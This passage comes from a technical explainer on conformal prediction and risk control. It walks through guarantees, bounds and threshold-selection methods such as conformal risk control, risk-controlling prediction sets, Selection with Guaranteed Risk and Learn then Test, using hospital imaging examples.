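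Both of these intervals are symmetric. *Conformalized quantile regression* instead starts from the model's estimates of two percentiles, such as the 5th and 95th, which can lie at different distances from the middle. The score is how far the true value falls outside this range, and is negative if the value falls inside. Calibration then moves each end outward by q, or inward if q is negative. If q is 0.3, the range widens by 0.3 years at each end.

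### Conformal risk control

Split conformal prediction counts a set as either right or wrong, but some sets can be partly right. Software that outlines polyps (growths in the gut) returns a set of pixels that may include 95% of a polyp or only half of it. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended the guarantee to the average of any bounded loss that never rises as the set grows.

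Let λ be a setting that controls the size of the sets, with a larger λ giving larger sets. For polyps, the set might contain every pixel whose probability of belonging to a polyp is at least 1 − λ. Let B be the largest possible loss and R̂(λ) the *empirical risk*, which is the average loss on the n calibration cases. The rule is to choose the smallest λ for which

n/(n + 1) · R̂(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

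The expected loss on a new case is then at most α, provided the largest setting always has a loss of at most α.

With n = 1,000, α = 0.1 and B = 1, the empirical risk may be at most (100.1 − 1)/1,000 = 0.0991. If the loss is 1 when a set misses the true finding and 0 otherwise, this allows at most 99 misses, so the sets must contain the true finding for at least 901 calibration images. The threshold is therefore the 901st smallest score, as in split conformal prediction, which is a special case of the rule.

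If the hospital also knew the correct answer for the new case, it could choose the smallest λ at which the average loss over all 1,001 cases is at most α. This ideal λ doesn't depend on the order of the cases, and the new case is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss is the average over all 1,001, which is at most α. Because the hospital doesn't know the loss on the new case, the rule uses the worst possible value, B, which makes λ at least as large as the ideal value. The loss never rises with λ, so the rule also keeps the expected loss at or below α.

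The worst-case assumption pushes the expected loss only slightly below the target α. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n + 1) if the cases are independent, the loss is never negative and there is no particular λ at which losses tend to jump. In the example, the expected loss is therefore between 9.8% and 10%. The factor of 2 can't be improved in general, although it falls to 1 for the simple loss that counts misses.

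Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on images of gut polyps from five public collections. The loss was the share of polyp pixels missed. They calibrated on 1,000 images with a target of 0.1 and measured the mean loss on the other 781. Over 1,000 random splits, the mean loss averaged 0.0987, with a standard deviation of 0.0114. In three other tests, on everyday photographs, a hierarchy of image labels and question answering, the mean loss was within 0.0004 of the target.

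The standard deviation shows that an average guarantee gives little assurance for any one calibration set. If the results were roughly normally distributed, the risk exceeded 0.1 in about 45% of the splits. Some of this variation comes from the limited number of test images, but a hospital that used the rule once could not be sure of meeting its target.

Averaging over pixels can also hide serious errors. A system that completely misses one polyp in ten and outlines the others perfectly has an average loss of 10%. The hospital can instead assign a loss of 1 when the set misses more than a fifth of a polyp and 0 otherwise. This loss still never rises as the set grows, so with α = 0.1 the rule would limit such failures to 10% of polyps on average. If the hospital has separate limits for several such losses, it can compute λ for each and use the largest.

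### When a larger set can increase the loss

The proof fails if the loss can rise with λ, because assuming the worst case might then lead to a λ with a higher loss. One such loss is the share of marked pixels that lie outside the polyp, since enlarging the set can add pixels from inside or outside it. Selective risk has the same problem. In the earlier example of ten X-rays, it rose from 12.5% to 20% when five images were answered instead of eight.

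Angelopoulos and colleagues constructed an example in which the rule fails badly. In a version with 20 calibration cases and α = 0.1, each case independently has a 30% chance of a loss of 1, and otherwise a loss of 0, at every setting of λ except the last. At the last setting, the loss is always 0. The rule accepts any setting with at most one loss among the 20 cases, which a bad setting achieves by luck about 0.8% of the time. With 10 bad settings, the rule usually reaches the safe one, and the expected loss is about 2%. With 100 bad settings, it is 16%, and with 1,000 it is 30%, three times the target. With enough bad settings, each with a high enough expected loss, the rule's expected loss can be arbitrarily close to B.

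This failure requires a search over many settings with few calibration cases. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, proved that for independent cases and m possible settings, the expected loss exceeds α by at most

D = B·√(ln(2m)/(2n)) + B/(2·√(2n·ln(2m))).

The last setting must have an average loss of at most α. With 1,000 calibration cases and 100 settings, D is 0.0563, so a target of 10% guarantees only an average loss of at most 15.6%. To guarantee 10%, the hospital would have to aim for about 4.4%, and the last setting would have to meet this lower target. With 10,000 cases, D falls to 0.0178. Doubling the number of settings, m, changes D little because D depends on m only through its logarithm. Aldirawi and colleagues also proved that the excess over the target can be of order √(ln(m)/n), so a better proof could improve the constants for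 this rule but not the rate.

An older remedy replaces each loss with the highest value it takes at the current λ or any larger one. The new loss never rises with λ, so the original guarantee applies, but the remedy is useless for abstention. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) expresses a selective risk target of α as a requirement that the average loss be at most α, where the loss is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong answer and α for an abstention. If the X-ray classifier answers 700 of 1,000 images and gets 35 wrong, the average loss with α = 0.05 is (35 + 300 × 0.05)/1,000, which is exactly 0.05. A stricter threshold can turn any right answer into an abstention, so under the remedy a right answer also has a loss of α. The average is then at least α at every threshold, and the extra term B/(n + 1) pushes the total over the limit, so the classifier never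 answers.

### Stability in place of monotonicity

Angelopoulos found a less wasteful approach by identifying what the original proof relies on. The proof compares the loss on one case when the setting is chosen from all n + 1 cases with the loss on it when the setting is chosen without that case. If the loss never rises with λ, leaving the case out can't increase its loss on average. For other losses it can, and Angelopoulos calls a method β-stable if the average increase is at most β. If such a method would have an expected loss of at most α − β with all n + 1 cases, its expected loss with n cases is at most α. When β is 0, this is the original guarantee.

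A method is unstable if removing one case can move the threshold a long way. In the example of the ten X-rays, with mistakes in fifth and ninth place and a target of 12.5%, the classifier can answer the top eight images, because one mistake in eight is exactly 12.5%. If we remove the top-ranked image, which the classifier read correctly, the same cutoff gives one mistake in seven, or 14.3%. The classifier must then stop before its first mistake, so it answers only three images.

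For selective classification, Angelopoulos proved that β is at most 2 · max(α, 1 − α) · E[K]/(n + 1), where K is the most places the threshold can move in the ranking when one case is left out. With n = 1,000, α = 0.1 and an average K of 3, the bound is about 0.5 percentage points. K tends to be small when the scores rank the inputs reasonably well, because the error rate then crosses the target quickly. The average loss counts abstentions too, so an excess of β in that loss becomes an excess of β divided by the answer rate in the selective risk. A system that seldom answers therefore needs a smaller β.

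Angelopoulos estimates β by repeatedly resampling the calibration set with replacement and measuring how much the loss increases when each case is left out. In a test on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90% on the images the model answered, the estimate was 0.006. Accuracy was slightly below 90% without a correction and slightly above it with one. For the share of marked pixels outside the polyp, the estimate with 500 calibration images was about 0.00007, and the correction made almost no difference.

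These corrections are much smaller than the 0.0563 that Aldirawi and colleagues' formula gives for 1,000 cases and 100 settings, but nobody has proved that the estimate of β is reliable. A hospital that uses the estimate has good evidence that its error rate is near the target, but no guarantee. If the hospital has tens of thousands of calibration cases, the formula is the safer choice, because D is then small.

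Aldirawi and colleagues compared the approaches on an object detector, using a loss that combined missed objects with a penalty for listing too many. They used 2,500 calibration images, 200 settings and a target loss of 0.33. Over 3,000 random splits, the measured loss exceeded the target about 48% of the time with the original rule, 45% with the estimated β and 1% with the correction D. With the correction D, the detector listed 8.7 objects per image on average, compared with 5.1 with the original rule.

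This comparison makes the original rule look worse than it is, because a rule that meets its target exactly on average should exceed it in about half of the splits. The corrected rule's exact guarantee also did not apply to this test. The guarantee requires the last setting to meet the lowered target, which was about 0.29, but the measured loss at that setting was about 0.32.

### Using up the permitted error

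When the loss never rises with λ, the rule can still be too cautious. Bai and Ramdas (2026), in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, developed a method that uses some of the error the rule could allow but doesn't. It relies on *e-values*, non-negative statistics whose expected value is at most 1 under a given hypothesis. When the rule is valid, the loss on a new case divided by α is an e-value. If its expected value is below 1, the rule permits less error than it could.

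To measure the shortfall, Bai and Ramdas take a collection of n + 1 cases, leave out each case in turn, apply the rule to the others and add up the losses on the cases left out. A rule is valid for all exchangeable data exactly when this total is at most (n + 1)α for every collection. If the total is below (n + 1)α, their method divides the difference equally among the n + 1 cases and lowers λ as far as the new limits allow. Since the hospital doesn't know the new case's label, the method has to check every possible label.

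For example, suppose there are two calibration cases, α is 0.5, and the loss is 1 − λ for a hard case and half of that for an easy one. A valid rule sets λ to 0.25 after two easy cases and to 0.4 after one case of each kind. In a collection of one hard and two easy cases, leaving out the hard case gives a loss of 0.75, and leaving out either easy case gives 0.3. These losses total 1.35, and the limit is 1.5. Each loss can therefore rise by 0.05, so λ after two easy cases can fall to 0.2. A collection of three easy cases allows an even lower λ, so the final choice is 0.2.

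The new rule never chooses a larger λ than the old one, and the process can start again from the new rule. Bai and Ramdas tested it on CIFAR-100, whose 100 categories form 20 groups of five. For each image, the system returned one category, a group of five or all 100. With 50 calibration images and a target of 15%, 500 rounds raised the average loss from 14.21% to 14.95% and reduced the mean set size from 10.77 to 8.92 categories. The first 50 rounds provided at least 95% of the gain in informativeness. The full 500 rounds took about 138 milliseconds per image, compared with 0.003 milliseconds for the original rule.

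The improvement helps most when labelled cases are scarce. With 1,000 calibration images, the original rule is within 0.2 percentage points of the target whenever the lower bound applies, which leaves little room to improve. The method also requires a loss that never rises with λ, so it can't restore the guarantee for selective risk.

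## Adding a confidence level to the guarantee

### One calibration set

A hospital may use one conformal threshold for years. If it was unlucky with its 1,000 calibration images, its prediction sets will contain the correct label less often than the 90% target for that whole period.

If the images are independent and no scores tie, we can calculate how much the set coverage varies. For each image, we take the share of all possible scores that lie below its score. These shares are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and the true set coverage is the 901st smallest of the 1,000 shares. As Angelopoulos and colleagues show, it therefore follows a Beta(901, 100) distribution, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points. If many hospitals each drew their own 1,000 images, 95% would have a set coverage between about 88% and 92%. About 48% would fall short of 90%, and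 one in ten would fall below 88.8%. With 100 images the range widens to between 84% and 95%, and with 10,000 it narrows to between 89.4% and 90.6%.

A hospital that can accept an error rate of 11% or 12% may decide that the average guarantee is good enough. It can also use a cruder formula, which *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) credits to Vovk. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate is at most α + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For 1,000 images, with α and δ both set to 10%, this formula gives a limit of 13.4%, while the Beta distribution gives 11.2%.

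These results require the data to be independent, not just exchangeable. Suppose the hospital shuffles a fixed collection of 1,001 X-rays, calibrates on the first 1,000 and tests on the last. The images are exchangeable, but the first 1,000 determine which one is left, so the prediction set for that image is either certain to contain the true finding or certain to miss it.

Holding out calibration data also matters. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that split conformal prediction, which does this, can guarantee good coverage for the particular sample a user has drawn, but *full* conformal prediction, which instead refits the model for each candidate label, can't. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a contrived score function for which full conformal prediction produces sets that never contain the truth for roughly a share α of samples.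 Ordinary score functions may do much better, but no general theorem guarantees it.

### Risk-controlling prediction sets

Bates and colleagues choose the threshold so that the true average loss exceeds α with probability at most δ. They call the resulting sets *risk-controlling prediction sets*.

As in conformal risk control, a setting λ determines the size of the sets, and the loss must never rise as they grow. The sets must also be *nested*, so that a larger λ never removes a candidate, and the largest setting must have zero risk. For example, let λ be the number of findings in the set, so λ = 2 returns the two most probable findings for every X-ray. Suppose that on the 1,000 calibration images, the set misses the true finding 200 times when λ = 1, 80 times when λ = 2, 30 times when λ = 3, 10 times when λ = 4 and never when λ = 5.

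The method also needs an *upper confidence bound* R̂⁺(λ), a number computed from the calibration losses that satisfies, for each fixed λ,

P(R(λ) ≤ R̂⁺(λ)) ≥ 1 − δ,

where R(λ) is the true average loss. For losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple one, which adds a margin to the empirical risk:

R̂⁺(λ) = R̂(λ) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The rule selects the smallest λ for which the bound is below α at that λ and at every larger one. The hospital therefore starts with the largest sets and shrinks them as long as the bound stays below α. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the margin is 0.034. The bound is 0.064 for three findings and 0.114 for two, so the hospital returns three.

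The hospital checks five bounds, each of which can fail with probability δ, but because the sets are nested, the chance of a bad choice is at most δ rather than 5δ. Suppose that sets of two findings have a true risk of 10.4% and sets of three have a true risk of 3.5%. The hospital can make a bad choice only by shrinking the sets to two findings or fewer, and to do that it must first get a bound below 10% at λ = 2. That bound would be below the true risk, which happens with probability at most δ. Errors in the other bounds can't cause a bad choice on their own.

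If the loss can rise with λ, as selective risk can, the bad settings may be scattered among the good ones, and each is another chance to accept a bad setting by mistake. The bounds must therefore hold at all the settings at once. With 100 settings, dividing δ equally among them raises the Hoeffding margin from 0.034 to 0.059.

### What the confidence costs

Hoeffding's margin is wider than necessary because it ignores how much the losses vary. If each loss is either 0 or 1, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution, and the hospital can use an *exact binomial bound*. Under this bound, the hospital may accept k misses if a system with a true error rate of α would produce k or fewer with probability below δ. The *Hoeffding-Bentkus bound* works for any loss between 0 and 1. It uses the tighter of two inequalities, a sharper version of Hoeffding's and one by Bentkus that multiplies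 the binomial probability by e (about 2.7).

The table gives the highest empirical risk that each bound permits when α = 0.1.

| Calibration cases | Confidence | Simple Hoeffding | Hoeffding-Bentkus | Exact binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.066 | 0.082 | 0.087 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.052 | 0.074 | 0.078 |
| 10,000 | 90% | 0.089 | 0.095 | 0.096 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 0.085 | 0.092 | 0.093 |

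The average guarantee permits the hospital 99 misses in 1,000 cases, a rate of 0.099. With the exact bound, requiring 90% confidence lowers the limit to 87. In split conformal prediction, the threshold becomes the 913th smallest score instead of the 901st. The true error rate then averages 8.8%, so most hospitals will be stricter than they meant to be.

Raising the confidence level from 90% to 99% widens the Hoeffding margin by a factor of only 1.4, while halving the margin at a given confidence level takes four times as many cases.

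In the example of sets with a fixed number of findings, the exact bound gives these results for 1,000 images:

| Loss level | Confidence | Misses permitted | Findings in each set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | average guarantee only | 99 | 2 |
| 10% | 90% | 87 | 2 |
| 10% | 99% | 78 | 3 |
| 5% | 90% | 40 | 3 |
| 1% | 90% | 5 | 5 |

The choice of bound can matter as much as the choice of confidence level. At 90% confidence and a loss level of 10%, the exact bound allows sets of two findings but the Hoeffding bound requires three, so using Hoeffding would give every radiologist an extra finding to rule out. More data can also shrink the sets. If the hospital had 10,000 images and sets of two findings missed on 800 of them, it could return two findings at 99% confidence.

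### Losses that vary little

Many losses can fall between 0 and 1. Suppose a system outlines 1,000 polyps and misses exactly 5% of the pixels in each. With a δ of 10%, the simple Hoeffding bound on its risk is 0.084 and the Hoeffding-Bentkus bound is 0.064. Both bounds are conservative, since losses this consistent leave little doubt about the average.

The Waudby-Smith-Ramdas bound takes the variation in losses into account. It tests each candidate value R for the true risk by tracking the money of an imaginary gambler, who starts with $1 and bets on each case in turn that its loss will be below R. If the true risk is R, the game is fair, and the gambler's money has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ dollars, or $10 when δ is 10%. If the money reaches $10, R is probably too high. The bound is the smallest R at which this happens. The formula bets more when earlier losses have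 varied little, so steady losses rule out high values of R after fewer cases. For the polyps, the bound is about 0.052.

In simulations, Bates and colleagues found that this bound beat the others for losses that vary continuously and roughly matched Hoeffding-Bentkus for losses of 0 or 1. They recommend it for any bounded loss except one that is always 0 or 1, for which they recommend always using the exact binomial bound. For a loss with no upper limit, they show that no useful bound exists without further assumptions, because a rare, very large loss could dominate the average and still be absent from every calibration set of realistic size.

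The normal approximation gives narrower margins but no guarantee for a finite sample, and in the simulations it could fail when the true risk was small. Bates and colleagues still used it for distances within proteins that AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure system, had predicted, because they had only 35 calibration proteins and the guaranteed bounds were too cautious to be useful. The risk came close to the target, but this is weak support for the approximation because measured distances weren't available, and the researchers used samples from AlphaFold's own predictions as the true distances.

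### How many calibration cases

The hospital needs the fewest calibration cases when the system makes no errors on them. A system with a true error rate of α gets all n independent cases right with probability (1 − α)ⁿ, so the hospital needs (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ. Certifying an error rate of 1% at 90% confidence takes 230 cases without an error, and certifying 0.1% takes 2,302. If the system makes one error, certifying 1% at the same confidence takes 388 cases.

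These minimums are poor targets for planning. A system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, has only a 32% chance of getting through 230 cases without an error, so the hospital would usually have to enlarge the prediction sets of a system that already met the error target.

Bates and colleagues consider a calibration set large enough when the upper bound is within 10% of the true risk. From their simulations with bounded losses, they suggest about 1,000 cases for a loss level of 10%, a few thousand for 1% and about 10,000 for 0.1%.

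This guidance looks optimistic for plain error rates, though its figures suit losses that vary less from case to case. With 90% confidence, the exact binomial bound typically needs about 1,700 cases to get within 10% of the true risk for an error rate of 10%, 19,000 for 1% and 190,000 for 0.1%. How close the bound gets depends on the number of errors, and the hospital needs nearly 200. A hospital with 10,000 cases and a 0.1% target still gets a valid guarantee, but its prediction sets will be noticeably larger than necessary.

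### When some misses matter more

In the brain-scan example, the loss is 100 for omitting a stroke and 0.1 for omitting a normal result. Dividing these losses by 100 puts them between 0 and 1, so the same procedure applies.

Weighting increases the amount of data needed. Suppose the hospital wants an average loss of at most 0.1 on the original scale. That is 0.1% of the largest loss, so the hospital needs about 2,300 scans even if the sets omit nothing on any calibration scan. If 2% of scans show a stroke and the sets omit 5% of the strokes, the average loss from strokes alone is 0.1, which corresponds to one missed stroke in 1,000 scans. The weights emphasize the errors that matter, but the hospital has very few examples of them.

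Weights also affect which diagnoses belong in a set. Bates and colleagues propose a *greedy* construction, which multiplies the estimated probability of each diagnosis by the loss from omitting it and includes the diagnoses with the largest products first. Suppose a scan has a 2% chance of showing a stroke, a 1% chance of showing a tumour and a 97% chance of being normal, and the losses from omitting these diagnoses are 100, 10 and 0.1. The products are 2, 0.1 and 0.097. With a threshold of 1, the set contains only "stroke", although the scan is almost certainly normal. The set is sensible as a list of diagnoses to rule out, but it would badly mislead a doctor who read it as a list of likely diagnoses.

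If each diagnosis has a fixed loss when omitted and the probabilities are exact, the greedy sets have the smallest average size of any sets with the same or lower risk. The argument is the same as for thresholding exact probabilities, with the products in place of the probabilities. If the losses depend on what else is in the set, the procedure recomputes the products after each addition, and the guarantee does not hold in general.

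Bates and colleagues tested outcome-weighted losses on ImageNet by giving each of its 1,000 categories a random loss between 0 and 1. They calibrated on 30,000 images and measured the risk on another 20,000, with α and δ both at 0.1. Over 100 random splits, the procedure met its guarantee. The average category has a loss of about 0.5, so the target allowed the sets to miss the true label on about one image in five. The sets used a plain threshold on the probability, without the weights, so the test doesn't show how much the greedy construction reduces the size of the sets.

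Their test on MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 categories of object, defined the loss differently, as the share of a photograph's objects that the set left out. With 4,000 calibration images, the method again controlled the risk at 10%. A conformal method that had to include every object in 90% of photographs returned larger sets, mostly because its requirement was different. A set that finds nine of ten objects counts as a loss of 0.1 under the first method and a complete failure under the second. Someone tagging holiday photographs would probably prefer the first method, while someone checking luggage for weapons might need the second.

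### The loss on a single case

A bound on the average allows large losses on individual cases. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Loss-Controlling Prediction*, instead bound the loss on the next case:

P(loss on the new case ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ.

For each setting λ, the method takes the n calibration losses, adds the largest possible loss to stand in for the new case, and finds the 1 − δ quantile. It chooses the smallest λ at which this quantile is at most α. If there are 1,000 calibration polyps and α and δ are both 0.1, the system may miss more than a tenth of the pixels on at most 99 of them.

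Neither guarantee implies the other. A system that misses 12% of the pixels on half of all polyps and none on the rest has an average loss of 6%, but its loss exceeds 10% for half of the polyps. If instead it misses one polyp in ten completely and 5% of the pixels on each of the others, its loss exceeds 10% for one polyp in ten, but the average is 14.5%. The bound on a single case suits a harm with a clear threshold, such as a remnant large enough to grow back. It is a poor choice if the harm keeps growing beyond the threshold, because a loss of 11% counts the same as a loss of 100%.

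The meaning of δ also differs. Bates and colleagues use it for the chance of drawing a calibration set that leads to too high an average loss, while Wang and colleagues use it for the chance that a case's loss exceeds the limit α, averaged over calibration sets as well as cases. Wang and colleagues' method is therefore equivalent to conformal risk control with a loss of 1 whenever the original loss exceeds α. It has the same weakness, which is that one unlucky calibration set can push the true share of bad cases above δ. A hospital that wants 90% confidence that at most 10% of polyps exceed the limit can apply the exact binomial bound to that share, which lowers the number of calibration polyps allowed over the limit from 99 to 87.

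Wang and colleagues tested their method on 20 public datasets with three kinds of classifier. The share of cases over the limit was always close to or below δ. On one three-class dataset, however, the sets averaged about two classes or more at every setting tried, so they ruled out little.

They also applied the method to forecasts of temperatures above 35°C on a grid covering parts of China, where the loss was the share of hot grid cells left out of the warning. Stricter values of α and δ enlarged the warned area, and a better neural network reduced it. The test included only days on which at least one cell was hot, because the loss is undefined otherwise. The guarantee therefore applies only to hot days, which a forecaster can't identify in advance, and it doesn't limit false alarms on cool days.

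Other measures fall between the average and the single case. *Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2026) extends the method of Bates and colleagues to a family of measures that can give large losses extra weight, such as the average over the worst tenth of cases. That average would distinguish a loss of 11% from one of 100%, but it would rely on fewer cases.

### Thresholds updated as data arrive

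A 90% confidence level applies to one calibration set of a size fixed in advance. If a hospital keeps labelling images after deployment and uses them to recompute its threshold every month, each new threshold is another chance for the true error rate to exceed α. Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, prove that under mild conditions, if the updates continue forever, the true error rate will exceed α infinitely often. This happens because a running average is occasionally further from its true value than any fixed multiple of 1/√n, while the usual margins shrink at that rate or faster.

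*Anytime-valid* risk control requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk is at most α at every calibration size. For losses between 0 and 1 and an α of at most one half, Hultberg and colleagues choose the smallest λ at which the empirical risk is at most α − γ, where

γ = 1.44 · √(α(1 − α)·h/n) and h = 2·ln(log₂(n/m) + 1) + ln(π²/(6δ)).

Here m is a calibration size that the hospital fixes in advance, and the formula applies once n reaches m. The term with two logarithms accounts for the endless updates and grows very slowly. Hultberg and colleagues also prove that no margin of this form can shrink faster and still be valid at all times.

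With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the method can return useful sets from as few as 53 images, but starting that early lowers the permitted empirical risk at 1,000 images to 0.066. If the hospital sets m to 1,000 instead, the permitted risk is 0.077 at 1,000 images and 0.090 at 10,000. The exact bound for a single calibration permits 0.087 and 0.096, so allowing unlimited updates lowers the permitted risk by about one percentage point at 1,000 images and by less at 10,000.

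A hospital that plans a limited number of updates can use the simpler exact binomial bound, with a smaller δ for each update. For 20 updates, a δ of 0.5% each time keeps the total chance of failure to at most 10%. The highest observed error rate this permits is 0.075 with 1,000 images and 0.092 with 10,000, about the same as with the anytime-valid method. The anytime-valid method is more useful when nobody knows how many updates there will be, or when staff might keep recomputing the threshold until they like the result.

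Hultberg and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data with a target error rate of 5%. With the margin for a single calibration, many runs exceeded the target at some point as the calibration set grew, while most runs with the anytime-valid margin never did. On ImageNet, the anytime-valid method needed only slightly more calibration images to match the set sizes of the other methods. All these results assume that old and new images come from the same distribution. That assumption becomes harder to believe the longer a hospital keeps collecting images.

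## Bounding the error among the answers given

### Prediction sets with one label

If a hospital with 90% prediction sets lets its classifier answer whenever a set contains exactly one finding, more of those answers can be wrong than the 10% it might expect. Suppose that 60% of the sets contain one finding, and that the larger sets miss the true finding 2.5% of the time. The larger sets then miss on 1% of all images. Since all the sets together miss on 10%, the sets with one finding must account for the other 9%. That is 9 wrong answers for every 60 given, or 15%.

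The guarantee behind the sets, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call marginal coverage in their textbook, averages over sets of every size. It implies only that at most 10% of all images get a single finding that is wrong. The error rate among images that get a single finding could therefore be as high as 16.7% (10/60) if they make up 60% of all images, or 50% (10/20) if they make up only 20%.

A classifier can produce a set with one finding even when its confidence is low. Suppose the sets include every finding with a probability of at least 0.15. An image with a probability of 0.48 for one finding and 0.13 for each of the other four then gets a set of one, and if the probabilities are exact, that finding is wrong 52% of the time.

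The hospital could allow for this by making the sets stricter. If it used 98% prediction sets and 40% of them contained one finding, at most 2/40, or 5%, of those answers would be wrong. But stricter sets are larger, so fewer of them contain one finding, and the hospital would have to try several levels to find one that works. The 5% is also a worst case, reached only if the larger sets never miss.

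Other guarantees have the same gap. In *BARS*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a system that repeatedly samples a language model's answer to a question and abstains if no answer leads clearly enough. They prove a bound on the probability that the system answers and is wrong, where "wrong" means different from the answer the model gives most often. They point out that the bound doesn't limit the error rate among the answers given. They tested a version of the system without the proven bound on 80 mathematics problems. It answered 40 and got 7 wrong, which is 8.75% of all the problems but 17.5% of the answers.

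### Why selective risk is harder to bound

As the ten X-rays showed, answering fewer images can raise the selective risk, because a stricter threshold may remove more right answers than wrong ones. The argument for risk-controlling prediction sets therefore doesn't apply to thresholds for answering.

The strictest thresholds are often the safest, but they are also the hardest to certify, because only answered calibration images count as evidence and these thresholds answer the fewest. Suppose a threshold answers 40 of the hospital's 1,000 images and gets all of them right. A classifier with a 5% error rate would also get all 40 right about 13% of the time, so the hospital can't claim a rate below 5% with 90% confidence. It would need 45 answers without a mistake to claim that.

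### Selection with Guaranteed Risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 algorithm, *Selection with Guaranteed Risk*, searches for a lenient threshold that still meets the target. For the hospital's 1,000 images, it works as follows:

1. Sort the calibration images by confidence score.
2. Set the threshold at the middle of the list, so that the classifier answers the top 500.
3. Count the mistakes among the answered images and compute the exact binomial upper bound on the selective risk.
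4. If the bound is below the target, move the threshold halfway towards the lenient end of the remaining range. Otherwise, move it halfway towards the strict end.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the search has tested ⌈log₂ 1,000⌉ = 10 thresholds.

The binomial bound suits a fixed threshold because each answered image then has the same probability of being wrong, the selective risk. To cover ten thresholds, the algorithm uses the *union bound*, by which the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate chances. With δ = 10%, each of the ten tests may have at most a 1% chance of failing.

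Suppose the hospital's target is 5%, and the classifier makes 10 mistakes on the top 500 images, 15 on the top 562, 22 on the top 625 and 48 on the top 750. The top 500 pass because the bound permits 13 mistakes. The search then tries 750, which fail, and 625, which fail because the bound permits only 18. Next it tries 562, which pass, and continues between 562 and 625. The published pseudocode returns the last threshold tested and its bound, even if that bound is above the target. A careful user would keep the most lenient threshold that passed.

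The CIFAR-10 results described earlier came from this algorithm, with about 5,000 calibration images. With the 1% target, 0.92% of the answers to the test images were wrong. Geifman and El-Yaniv's main result was on ImageNet, where they used about 25,000 calibration images and a δ of 0.001. With a 2% target, a ResNet-50 network answered 59.4% of the test images and the older VGG-16 answered 53.5%.

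The ImageNet result used the *top-5* error, which counts an answer as right if the true label is among the network's five most probable. In effect, the system returned sets of five labels. When the single most probable label had to be right, ResNet-50 could answer for only 25.9% of the images at the same 2% target. These networks are old, and a more accurate network should answer for more images at the same target, so the figures matter mainly as early evidence that the method could work.

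### Does the union bound cover a search?

The proof of the guarantee treats the ten thresholds as fixed in advance, but each threshold after the first depends on the mistakes counted so far. The second test could be at 250 or 750 images, the third could be at any of four places, and by the tenth round the search could reach almost any position in the list. A union bound over everything the search might test needs about 1,000 terms rather than ten.

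If the classifier answers 700 images, the binomial bound for a 5% target at 90% confidence permits 27 mistakes for a single threshold chosen in advance, 21 if the hospital divides δ by ten, and 15 if it divides δ by 1,000.

The smaller correction is enough if the candidate thresholds are fixed before calibration and the true selective risk never falls as the classifier answers more. Call a threshold bad if its true risk is above the target, and good otherwise. Once the search rejects a good threshold, it only tests stricter ones, which are also good. So before the search first accepts a bad threshold, it must have accepted every good one it tested and rejected every bad one. The true risks alone determine the sequence of thresholds tested up to that point. This sequence contains at most ten thresholds, so correcting for ten tests is enough.

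This argument fails if the true risk can fall as the classifier answers more often, and the published proof sketch doesn't cover that case. In all 38 settings that Geifman and El-Yaniv reported, the error on the test images was below the bound. This is only mildly reassuring, because many of the settings shared the same images and network. A hospital that wants a complete proof for any confidence score needs either the larger correction or a different search.

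### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) treats choosing a threshold as testing many hypotheses. Each hypothesis is that a candidate threshold's true risk exceeds α. For each threshold, the hospital computes a *p-value*, which here is the probability that a classifier with an error rate of exactly α would make no more mistakes than the hospital observed on the same number of answers. A small p-value is evidence that the threshold's true risk is at most α.

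The simplest way to allow for many tests is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides δ by the number of thresholds. *Fixed-sequence testing* uses the full δ for each test. The hospital orders the thresholds, usually from strict to lenient, without looking at the calibration data. It then tests them in that order, stops at the first failure and keeps the thresholds that passed.

Suppose the hospital has fixed seven thresholds in advance, with α = 5% and δ = 10%.

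| Calibration images answered | Mistakes | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.006 | pass |
| 200 | 1 | 0.0004 | pass |
| 300 | 3 | 0.0002 | pass |
| 400 | 6 | 0.0002 | pass |
| 500 | 10 | 0.0005 | pass |
| 600 | 19 | 0.019 | pass |
| 700 | 35 | 0.5 | stop |

The hospital can use the threshold at which the model answers on 600 images. With the Bonferroni correction, each p-value would have to be at most 0.014, so the most lenient threshold the hospital could use would be the one at which the model answers on 500.

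Running seven tests at the full δ is safe for the same reason that checking several sizes of nested sets was. The procedure tests the thresholds in an order fixed in advance and stops at the first failure, so it can accept a bad threshold only if it accepts the first bad one in the sequence, which happens with probability at most δ. This holds even if the risk rises and falls along the sequence. The guarantee covers all the accepted thresholds at once, so the hospital may use the same data to choose among them, for example by taking the one with the highest answer rate.

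The stopping rule makes the starting point important. If the sequence had begun with a threshold at which the model answered 40 images, the p-value would have been 0.13 even with no errors, and the procedure would have stopped without accepting any threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest starting from several points in the sequence and dividing δ among them. This also helps if the risk rises briefly and then falls again.

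They tested selective classification on ImageNet with 5,000 calibration images, 45,000 validation images and 1,001 evenly spaced thresholds. They set the target error at 15% and δ at 10%, and repeated the test over 100 random splits. They left out thresholds that answered fewer than 25 calibration images, which is a reasonable minimum for a 15% target but too low for 5%. Across their experiments, fixed-sequence testing had much more power to certify thresholds than the Bonferroni correction. A bound that had to hold at every threshold at once did poorly.

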